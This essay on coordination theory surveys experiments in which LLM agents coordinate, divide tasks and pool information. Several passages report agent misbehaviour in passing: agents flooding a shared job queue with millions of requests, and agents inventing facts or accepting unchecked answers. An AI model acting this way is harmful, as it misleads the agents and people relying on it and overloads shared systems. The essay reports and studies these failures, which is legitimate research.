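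The psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed a third explanation, virtual bargaining, in 2014. Each player imagines what the two would agree to if they could talk, and then does her part. In Hi-Lo they would agree on High at once. Because each imagined bargainer keeps her own interests, the two may not choose what is best for the group on average. Karpus and Gold describe a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, but the first player gets 5 by defecting alone, leaving the second with 0. A team that maximised its average payoff would have the first player defect and the second cooperate, for an average of 2.5. The second player would be unlikely to agree to that, since she can be sure of at least 1 by defecting. But Sugden also requires a team's plan to benefit every member, so his theory is close to virtual bargaining on this point.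 Virtual bargaining also leaves unexplained why a player should keep an agreement that nobody made, or expect the other player to keep it.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

Hi-Lo cannot test these theories against one another, because they all predict High. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) used games in which the predictions differ. In one game, two players earned money only if they picked the same option out of four. Three options paid each player 10 and the fourth paid 9, and players could not tell the three tens apart.

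A level-1 player assumes that their partner picks at random from the three tens and the nine. A ten then has an expected payoff of 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 and the nine 2.25, so the player picks a ten. A team reasoner compares plans for both players. If both aim for a ten, they have a one in three chance of picking the same one, so each can expect 3.33. If both choose the nine, each gets 9 for certain.

Bardsley and colleagues ran similar experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham and got opposite results. The Amsterdam players mostly behaved like team reasoners, while the Nottingham players behaved more as the cognitive hierarchy model predicts. Participants at both sites had also done tasks with words, which involved picking the odd one out in Amsterdam and left more room for picking favourites in Nottingham. The researchers suspected that these ways of choosing had carried over to the tasks with numbers.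 If so, a slight change in the accompanying tasks was enough to change how people reasoned, or at least what they noticed.

Bardsley and Ule point out that even the Amsterdam result has another explanation. A player might lump the tens together and see only two options, "any ten" and "the nine". If she thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either, the nine is her best reply, so she makes the team's choice without thinking as a team.

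Bardsley and Ule therefore designed a riskier game. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and if they differ, each loses the larger number. Both players do best if they both choose 10. Against a partner who chooses at random, 10 is the worst choice, with an average loss of 8, and the best choices are 2 and 3, with an average loss of 5.2. Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 28 chose 10 when playing with another person, and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When a computer chose the partner's number at random, 6 of the 44 chose 10. So most of them didn't treat a human partner as someone choosing at random.

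In a second experiment, with 90 people, Bardsley and Ule made the best number harder to work out, to see whether players would begin to doubt their partners. In each of three versions, about half still chose the team's best number. But there was some sign of doubt. When people learned that a computer would make the team's best choice in their partner's place, 35 changed their number, and 26 of those had chosen a lower number with a human partner. Both experiments count against the idea that people coordinate by responding as if their partner chose at random. But they don't distinguish team reasoning from payoff dominance or virtual bargaining, which also recommend 10 in the first game.

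Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden tested team reasoning on eleven games in which two players each picked one of three slices of a pie and earned money only if they picked the same slice. Karpus and Gold report the results, five of which appear below. Each pair of numbers gives the two players' payoffs. Under the experimenters' understanding of team reasoning, players should pick the third slice in every game, because nothing helps them choose between the first two.

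| First slice | Second slice | Third slice | Share choosing the third slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% |
| 9, 11 | 11, 9 | 10, 10 | 86% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |

The third slice was the most common choice in seven of the eleven games. Cognitive hierarchy theory could explain three of those seven and all four of the others. The fourth row is particularly hard for team reasoning to explain, because most people chose one of the two tens even though choosing the nine would have been better for both players. Two players who each pick a ten at random will match half the time, for an average payoff of 5, while the nine is worth 9 if both choose it.

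Karpus and Gold suggest that a team might first discard any outcome if there is another that every member prefers, and then look for one that stands out among those left. This would fit three of the four failures. But a theory is hard to refute if its proponents can revise the team's goal after seeing the results, and this revision needs new experiments.

Cooperation is harder to explain as a best reply in the games that Andrew Colman and colleagues used in 2008. In one of them, both players got 8 if they made the choice that was best for the team, but either could then have got 9 by switching alone. Whatever a self-interested player believes about her partner, the team's choice is never strictly better for her than the alternative. In four of five such games, slightly more than half of the participants made the team's choice, and in the fifth 86% did. An altruist who expected her partner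 to cooperate might have made the same choice, so this result doesn't show that people were thinking as a group either.

Colman and Gold (2017) call team reasoning a convincing solution to the problem of choosing the outcome that is best for all. But Karpus and Gold judge the experimental evidence that people reason this way to be "at best, mixed", and none of the experiments they review tried to test what causes people to adopt team reasoning.

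### Two people moving a table

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about intentions. Suppose Ana and Ben carry a table through a doorway. They seem to be doing one thing together, and philosophers disagree about what makes this so.

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988 that acting together takes individual intentions and a network of beliefs. When Ana and Ben lift something together, Ana intends to lift her end, believes that Ben will lift his, believes that he believes she will lift hers, and so on. Gold and Sugden object that this account is too broad. Ana and Ben might both want a valuable object, with Ana always grabbing it and Ben always backing down to avoid a fight. Each intends to do their own part and correctly expects the other to do theirs, but they are hardly acting together. Tuomela and Miller added conditions about joint goals, though Gold and Sugden find it unclear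 how these exclude such cases.

John Searle concluded in 1990 that a "we-intention" is a basic kind of attitude that no combination of individual intentions can replace. When Ana helps move a table, her intention is "we move the table by means of my lifting this end." This intention is entirely in her own mind, and Searle accepted that she could have it even if she wrongly believed someone was at the other end. His account distinguishes Ana from someone who lifts one end only because she predicts that a stranger will lift the other. But Gold and Sugden object that Searle relies on the ideas of cooperation and a collective goal without explaining them.

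Margaret Gilbert holds that Ana and Ben must have committed themselves jointly. When Ana says "Shall we move this?" and Ben picks up his end, they form what Gilbert calls a plural subject. If Ben then puts his end down halfway and wanders off, Gilbert would say he has broken an obligation to Ana that was part of what they were doing together, whether or not leaving was morally wrong. Searle's account includes no such obligation.

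Michael Bratman tried to show that ordinary individual intentions suffice for joint action if they interlock. In his account, Ana and Ben each intend that the two of them move the table through plans that fit together, and this is common knowledge between them. If Ana has been heading for the front door and Ben for the back, both are disposed to resolve the conflict, and if Ben stumbles, Ana waits. A critic might say that intending "that we move the table" already assumes a joint action. Bratman answers by describing the outcome neutrally, as something that two people's efforts could also produce without cooperation.

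Gold and Sugden point out that Bratman's account leaves open how the members of a group settle on their actions. Bratman set aside one-off choices such as Hi-Lo because his subject was activity in which people keep adjusting to each other. Gold and Sugden think an intention is collective because of the reasoning behind it. Ana's intention is collective if she lifts her end of the table because she asked what the two of them should do, but not if she lifts it because she predicted that Ben would lift his, even though the table may move in the same way. These philosophers disagree more about what counts as acting together than about what it takes to move a table, and none of them requires Ana to think that Ben is herself.

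### Whether a group identity helps

People can come to favour a group on very slight grounds. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues assigned schoolboys to two groups at random, but told them the groups were based on whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then divided money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and could give nothing to himself. The boys tended to favour their own group, and often gave it less money than they could have so that it would stay further ahead of the other group. Psychologists call such groups "minimal" because the basis for dividing people is arbitrary. Because the experimenters decide who goes in each group, any difference in behaviour must come from the grouping and not from the sort of people who join.

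Tajfel's boys had no coordination problem, and a preference for being ahead can reduce the total that everyone gets. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) combined minimal groups with economic games, in which people's choices affect their own and each other's earnings, and estimated how much weight people gave to a partner's payoff. With a partner from their own group, people showed 47% more charity when ahead and 93% less envy when behind. They were also 19% more likely to reward a partner's good behaviour, 13% less likely to punish bad behaviour, and more likely to choose the option that gave the pair the most in total. Chen and Li attribute all these results to greater altruism towards members of one's own group.

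These are averages, but *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) classes only some of its participants as "groupy". Groupy participants were more common in the American counties where manufacturing's share of employment had fallen most.

More altruism towards one's own group doesn't help in Hi-Lo, but it can help in games where the best outcome is risky, such as the minimum-effort game. In this game, everyone chooses how hard to work, each pays for their own effort, and the group's result depends on whoever works least. Suppose two players each put in one or two units of effort. Each earns 4 for every unit of the lower effort and pays 3 for every unit of their own.

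| | Second works hard | Second takes it easy |
|---|---|---|
| **First works hard** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **First takes it easy** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

These are the stag hunt payoffs with 2 subtracted from each, so a self-interested player should work hard only if she thinks the other will do so with probability above 3/4. If she cares about the other's payoff half as much as her own, the threshold drops to 1/2, but she is still choosing a best reply as an individual.

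*The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (Chen and Chen, 2011) reports a laboratory test of this idea. In its model, the weight that players put on each other's payoffs depends on whether they belong to the same group. Chen and Chen set the cost of effort high enough that players with no group identity ended up at the inefficient, low-effort equilibrium. Over repeated play, players with a salient group identity learned to coordinate on high effort with members of their own group. Chen and Chen's explanation is that group identity changes what people want, which doesn't require anyone to ask "what should we do?"

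Group identity can help in such a game without being necessary for coordination. In Hi-Lo, 54 of 56 students chose High without anyone dividing them into groups, which seems to be a counterexample to the claim that group identity is necessary. Someone defending that claim could answer that the game itself made them a group. Bacharach thought that Hi-Lo normally prompts the "we" frame, and Bardsley and Ule suggest that people whose outcomes rise and fall together may identify with each other by default. This may be true, but it risks making the claim untestable, because every success then counts as evidence of a group identity that nobody measured. Karpus and Gold propose testing the claim by encouraging either "we" thinking or "I" thinking before people play a simple coordination game and seeing whether their choices change.

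The level-1 player shows that not every agent needs to think as a group to choose High. She has no concept of a group and chooses High by multiplying its payoff of 10 by the 1/2 chance that her partner chooses it too. Defenders of team reasoning can still argue that group thinking is necessary for players who are fully rational and know only that about each other. Such players have no grounds for assuming that a partner chooses at random, and asking "what should we do?" may be the only way for them to find a reason to choose High without simply adopting a rule that says to.

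## Matching or dividing choices without talking

Hi-Lo has a single best outcome, but many coordination problems have several equally good ones, so asking "what should we do?" does not tell anyone which to choose. Two friends who lose each other in a department store need to go to the same place, and any of a dozen places would do. This is a matching task, in which players succeed if they all make the same choice. The compiler team's choice of bugs is a dividing task, which requires everyone to choose differently.

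If two agents each pick at random from n interchangeable options, they match with probability 1/n. With ten options, they match one time in ten and pick different options the other nine. Avoiding a collision quickly gets harder as more agents join. Five agents can choose among five tasks in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways, and only 5! = 120 of these give every agent a task of its own, so they avoid a collision about 3.8% of the time. With sixteen agents and sixteen tasks, the chance is about one in 880,000. Spare tasks greatly improve the odds, and sixteen agents choosing among 500 tasks all pick different ones 78% of the time. This may be part of why Carlini's instances did well while hundreds of separate tests were failing.

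Real agents lean towards some options. Suppose two agents have the same leanings, so that each chooses option i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other. Then:

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

P(differ) = 1 − P(match)

Two agents with no leaning between two options match half the time. If each chooses the first option 90% of the time, they match 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. This raises their success rate by 32 percentage points if they need to match and lowers it by the same amount if they need to differ. The formula does not depend on who the agents think they are. Agents with the same leanings who need to differ can do no better than choose evenly at random unless something tells them apart, as it did for the two agents answering alarms.

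### Focal points, conventions and past play

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people match each other's choices without talking far more often than they would by chance. When he asked people to call heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them picked at random would match about 75% of the time. He also asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, where trains from New Haven arrive, and almost all chose noon. An option that stands out like this is called a focal point. Team reasoning is one explanation of why people choose focal points, but the choice also depends on a shared background, so a stranger to New York might never think of the station.

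The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969). In his account, a regularity in behavior is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do, because it solves a recurring coordination problem. All of this must be common knowledge, and a different regularity could have solved the problem too. One of his examples is a telephone call that gets cut off, after which one person should call back and the other should wait. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, the original caller called back. Everyone followed the same rule, but it gave the two people different things to do because one had placed the call and the other had received it.

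Conventions and focal points both need labels that the players share. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller asked in 1990 what players can do without any. In their model, two players repeat a matching game and see what the other chose after each round, but one player's "first option" may be the other's "third", so nothing stands out at the start. After the first round, they can use their history. If they match, they can stay with that option. If they miss and there are three options, exactly one remains that neither has tried, so both can choose it next. If they miss with two options, nothing stands out and they have to keep choosing at random. They therefore need 2 rounds on average to match with two options, but only 1⅔ with three. With four or more, they can each toss a coin between the two options they have just used, and will match in fewer than three rounds on average. Even with a hundred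 options this holds, whereas choosing at random from all of them every time would take a hundred rounds on average. History can also create roles in a dividing game, since two players who happen to choose differently can each keep what they have. In either game, each player must expect the other to read the history in the same way.

Language models share a great deal of background from their training text, which should help them find focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than twenty models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. When told simply to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they lost much of this lead, roughly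 matching people on the Amsterdam questions and doing clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from their similarity, since they already agreed without being asked to coordinate. Groups of models from one family also agreed more than mixed groups, because their answers varied less.

Longer reasoning did not help. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose whichever option came first in the list, a rule that fails if two agents see the list in different orders. On the Nottingham questions, the models favoured options in the middle, while people used a wider range of cues. The models matched or outperformed people when asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, but asking for the most salient option had little effect.

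### Conventions in a population of one model

Unlike the models in that study, the agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) had a history with one another. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents from a population each gave one of two words. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. To simulate very large populations, the researchers measured how likely a model was to give each word after every possible history, and had the simulated agents choose with those probabilities.

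Almost every population settled on a single word, and the population's size affected which one. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its populations settled on "African" 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100, and practically always with 1,000. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can fill everyone's memory with either word. In a large group, these chance matches average out, and the result depends on how the model responds to a mixed history. That response can even overturn the model's initial preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended towards "gay". Flint and colleagues also found that populations of different models could settle on opposite words even when single agents had nearly the same preferences.

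The model's task in this experiment was to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" would choose. The prompt did not include the number of other players or how they met. The model therefore had no reason to think of itself as a member of a group, or even as a player, yet the simulated agents still arrived at a common word. A memory of five encounters and a tendency to repeat what had worked were enough for them to match. Matching alone would not meet Lewis's definition of a convention, which requires mutual expectations that everyone knows about.

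### Partners who have never practised together

A convention that works within one group can fail with outsiders. AI researchers met this problem when they trained agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies can score very highly together by using private signals that mean nothing to other agents. Researchers therefore began to test zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents have to work together the first time they meet. The average score of these pairings is called the cross-play score.

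Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play in 2020. In their simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers. They score 1 if both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its copy. But separately trained agents may settle on different levers, so they score only 1/9 on average when paired. Other-play trains an agent with a partner whose labels are randomly shuffled in ways that leave the game unchanged. Training maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random shuffle of this kind. A shuffle can swap any of the nine equal levers with each other but never moves the tenth, so the agent learns to pull the tenth. A team reasoner facing three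 tens and a nine likewise chooses the nine because it is the only option that can't be confused with another.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on Cat and Dog, a game with a similar safe option. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn on a light for Bob or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which gains them 1. If the game continues, Bob guesses the animal or declines to guess. The pair gain 10 points if he guesses right, lose 10 if he guesses wrong, and gain half a point if he declines. If "on" means "cat" to both of them, they score 10, but "on" could equally well mean "dog". If Bob guesses, and q is the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends, signalling scores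 10q − 10(1 − q) on average. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if q is above 3/4, and strangers with no convention should remove the wall.

Hayler and colleagues told the models in the prompt that they would meet partners from other developers, but most models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for "cat" and did well when paired with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" naturally meant "dog". The researchers also asked models to write programs that played both roles, then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another.

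| Model | Program paired with itself | Paired with another program by the same model | Paired with programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its exact values mean little. It does show that coming from the same model is not enough to make programs agree. Gemini's programs agreed because Gemini wrote the same convention each time, while Claude's usually disagreed. Many programs used alphabetical order to match "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off".

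In one variant, Hayler and colleagues told each model that its partner was an identical instance of itself. A model with a stable habit could have used this information to score 10, but play got worse. When playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. The model acted as if it and its copy shared a convention, though they had none. Gemini had coordinated with itself without being told who its partner was.

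Words can also supply a focal point that an agent trained on payoffs alone would miss. In a small card-signalling game, programs written by different models converged on matching A with 1 and C with 2, and scored 9.53 out of 10, compared with 8 for the safe option. But in a version where only the opposite pairing earned the full 10, the tendency to follow alphabetical order lowered the score to 6.48. When one lever was worth 1.01 and another had a big red arrow beside it, all six programs by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow.

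Similar failures appeared in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. In a reduced version with a top score of 9, the models scored well below the 7.7 achieved by an agent trained with reinforcement learning. Often the player receiving a hint assumed that every card it pointed to should be played, but the player giving the hint was not following that rule.

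Hayler and colleagues then turned the idea behind other-play into a short instruction, which told the models to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. With this instruction, the models they tested in Cat and Dog took down the wall in every pairing and scored 5. The instruction worked less well in a ten-round version, where players could have built a convention from past play, as in Crawford and Haller's model. Playing with copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 had averaged 83 points and Grok 4.1 Fast 96, but with the instruction both played safe in every round and scored 50.

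Longer reasoning sometimes helped. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time when it reasoned at length and never when it reasoned briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at its highest reasoning setting, less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### When copies have to differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison between the two tasks. Thirteen models each played single-round games with a copy of themselves, without exchanging messages. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. Most models scored above 0 in games that rewarded matching. In the game that rewarded differing, several did far worse than random choice, and three of Google's small Gemma models scored below −0.5. In the simplest case, with two options and a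 payoff only for differing, a score of −0.5 would mean that the copies chose the same option three times out of four. The models could have scored about 0 by giving each option equal probability, which the answer format allowed.

The two most capable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in nearly all the games, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the dividing game. How it managed this is unclear. The researchers addressed the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, which could have given them a way to choose differently, but they write in their discussion that the models had no player number to break the tie with. Every model knew in every game that its partner was a copy. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that this knowledge helps in matching and hurts in dividing. But without a comparison group that lacked this knowledge, the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about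 the likeness from the effect of the likeness itself.

Computer scientists have long studied a dividing problem called the dining philosophers. Several philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their right at the same moment, each waits forever for a second fork, which is called a deadlock. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on this problem. When three philosophers chose simultaneously, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of runs without messages and in all runs when neighbours could send each other short messages, which arrived a step late. Reports that language models deadlock in 95 to 100% of runs when they choose simultaneously come from these results, which cover only one model and one table size, with 20 runs in each condition. At a table of five, without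 messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and Grok 4.1 in 70%. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when the philosophers acted one at a time, without messages, and could see what the others had done.

A smaller table is harder because there are fewer chances for someone to differ. If each philosopher reaches left or right at random, three will all reach the same way on the first move with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, and five with probability 1/16. GPT-5.2 did worse than random because of its reasoning. In one run, all three philosophers decided to follow a "consistent" order and so took the right fork first. This resembles the textbook solution, in which the forks are numbered and each philosopher picks up the lower-numbered one first. At a round table, that rule makes one philosopher reach with the opposite hand from the others. Under "right first", each philosopher takes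 a different fork, so all of them end up holding one.

In a later version of the paper, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested Gemini 2.5 Flash at a table of five. It deadlocked in 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents acting at random. There were no deadlocks in 20 runs when an extra paragraph in the prompt told each agent to choose its first fork according to whether its seat number was odd or even. The same was true when the paragraph told agents to randomize when they reached for a fork. Asking each agent to reason about what the others would do reduced deadlocks to 5%. All the philosophers were still the same model, but they now had a rule that made them act differently from one another.

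Agents can also avoid deadlock without ever eating. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had newer models act one at a time in a random order. At a table of five, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 17%, but its philosophers never ate.

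The same pattern appears in less artificial work. Developers sharing a repository normally need different names for separate branches, but in one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents named a branch "mvp-game-loop" without being given a list to choose from. That much agreement would have been impressive in a matching game, since two of the agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number of requests. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents' similarity may not fully explain this result. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often than the others, so quite different agents might have flooded the queue too.

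### Agreeing on who goes first

Agents can turn a dividing task into a matching task if they have names for one another. If two people at a doorway both think "the older one first", they have matched on a person, so one goes and the other waits. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) used this idea with simulated robots on a grid. Two to six robots each had to reach a different goal. Each robot's language model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. When several robots wanted the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it. If they all named the same one, that robot took the goal and the rest moved on to their next choice.

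In one example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, robot 2 has to travel 8 steps to H. If robot 2 takes G instead, both robots arrive within 5 steps. Both can see the distances, so both can work out that they should name robot 2 to take G.

Seven small open-weight models faced 8,511 such conflicts in total. The rate at which all the robots in a conflict named the same winner on the first attempt ranged from 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 99.0% for Gemma 4 12B, and five of the seven models exceeded 90%. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they chose at random, so Llama's rate is not much better than chance. When the robots disagreed twice, the program picked a winner at random.

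A fixed rule that the lowest-numbered robot always wins would have produced agreement every time without any reasoning. Sinishaw and colleagues ran that rule from the same starting rankings, and it took an average of 0.28 to 2.76 more steps than the models did, depending on the model. The models were faster because they often agreed on a better winner. Gemma 4 12B averaged 13.78 steps, compared with 13.17 for the best possible assignment.

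Agents that refuse to settle on an arbitrary winner can get stuck. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a bridge that collapses if two players stay on it together for too long, so one has to cross while the other holds back. The instruction against reversible roles, which had worked well in Cat and Dog, raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to step on. Its average score still improved, since a standoff lowers the score far less than a collapse does. But one player has to go first, and when the players are otherwise identical, any choice between them is arbitrary. The robots on the grid could make such a choice because they shared a list of names and each knew which name was its own.

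## Sharing information and work under a common goal

The robots on the grid exchanged only their rankings of the goals. Agents that can send any message can also report facts the others lack, say what they are about to do, and divide up the work. When their interests align, they have good reason to believe one another.

### Why agents with the same goal can trust what they hear

Suppose a speaker knows the state of the world, a listener chooses an action, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the action and the state. If the speaker tells the truth, the listener can pick the action with the highest payoff. A lie can't lead the listener to a better action, and the speaker would share any loss. This reasoning depends on the listener making good use of the truth. A speaker who expects the listener to draw the wrong conclusion from a true report might prefer to distort it.

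Announcements of plans can be credible for the same reason. In Hi-Lo, a player who intends to choose Low has no motive to say "High", because a listener who believed it would choose High and both would get nothing. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who intends to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so falsely promising to hunt stag doesn't lower his payoff. If the operator pays both hunters the total catch, the same lie lowers his payoff from 6 to 3, because the other hunter catches nothing instead of a hare.

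Messages can also assign roles. Two instances that choose at random between the parser bug and the linker bug pick the same one half the time. Suppose instead that each tosses a coin to pick a bug and announces its pick. If the picks differ, each takes the bug it announced, and if they match, both toss and announce again. After k matching rounds, they stop announcing and choose at random. The chance of a collision is (1/2)^(k+1), so three rounds reduce it from 1/2 to 1/16. This works only if the two tosses are independent, which is doubtful for copies that reason alike.

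For any of this to help, each agent must believe that the other wants the same outcome, understands the words in the same way and will act on them, but it needn't believe that the other is itself. Even agents with a common goal can fail to use their messages well. The speaker has no reason to choose its words carefully if the listener ignores them, and the listener has no reason to pay attention if the messages are meaningless. The agents can stay stuck in this way, like two players who both choose Low, even though both would prefer to communicate.

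### Pooling what each agent knows

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on small mazes. They made two copies of each map and hid about half the squares on each, so the two together showed the whole maze. Two agents with one map each then talked for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. For comparison, the researchers gave both partial maps to a single agent. Nearly every model did worse working with a copy of itself than working alone.

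Two agents running on the same model can still use different notation. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3 working through a maze, one agent gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. Neither noticed, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) look the same either way. OpenAI's o3 avoided this problem in one example by first describing its coordinates in full and asking for the squares it could not see. Pairs that did more to establish this kind of common ground tended to get further through the maze.

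Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the comparison to 32 kinds of task. They define the tax as the average score of one agent with all the information minus the average score of two copies that each have half and can talk. Among their eleven models, the weakest lost roughly half of their single-agent score, and stronger models lost less. In failed conversations, agents typically invented facts, did not ask for information they lacked, did not combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding one instruction against each of these four faults to the prompt closed a substantial part of the gap, so the models could evidently avoid the faults but often didn't unless prompted.

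Agents in these tasks knew that they lacked something, but in a "hidden profile" task nobody is told that the members have different information. Social psychologists devised such tasks to study human groups. The facts everyone has favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by combining the facts that each holds alone. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives the example of four agents choosing where to send people in an emergency. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving a hill that had looked like the worst choice.

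Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups chose correctly 39% of the time after discussion, compared with 60% for people who had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 23% and 73%.

Li and colleagues then changed GPT-4.1's instructions on those three tasks. Telling the agents to be cooperative left accuracy at 20 to 24%, so a lack of goodwill was probably not the problem. Telling them that their information might differ raised it to 37%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47%. On a larger set of 18 tasks, ordinary discussion succeeded only 4% of the time, but accuracy rose to 93% when the researchers added all of each agent's facts to its first message. GPT-4.1 could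 therefore combine the facts once they were shared. Accuracy was nearly as high, at 80%, with a short procedure. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and the agents then summed up the evidence before voting. The agents had not recognised what the others might not know, and an organised discussion largely made up for this.

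Anthropic ran a similar test in 2026 with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, though single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. These groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance, so the shared facts had misled them and they had not corrected the error by talking. Every group, successful or not, ran on a single model, so having the same model in common can't explain the difference.

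Making agents more trusting would not be a safe remedy. A hidden-profile group has to listen to one member who contradicts the apparent consensus, but that member could be mistaken or lying. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

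### When helping costs nothing

An agent may keep a fact to itself because it doesn't realise that anyone needs it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents in a setting that ruled out this explanation. Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds at a fictional company. They start with different shares of 100 pieces of information, and a public directory shows who holds each piece. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, without penalty. It keeps a copy of whatever it sends.

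The prompt tells each of the ten agents to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue, but the $10,000 for each task is credited to the agent that submits it. Sending a correct piece doesn't change the sender's revenue and can only help the total. An agent that follows the instruction should therefore answer every request, whatever it expects the others to do. Unlike Hi-Lo, the game has no equilibrium selection problem that team reasoning or a shared self-conception might solve.

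Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. It needs two rounds per task, so in 20 rounds, ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. In practice they finished 204. The table gives each language model's output as a percentage of that figure.

| Model | Normal rules | Requests automated | Answers automated |
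|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
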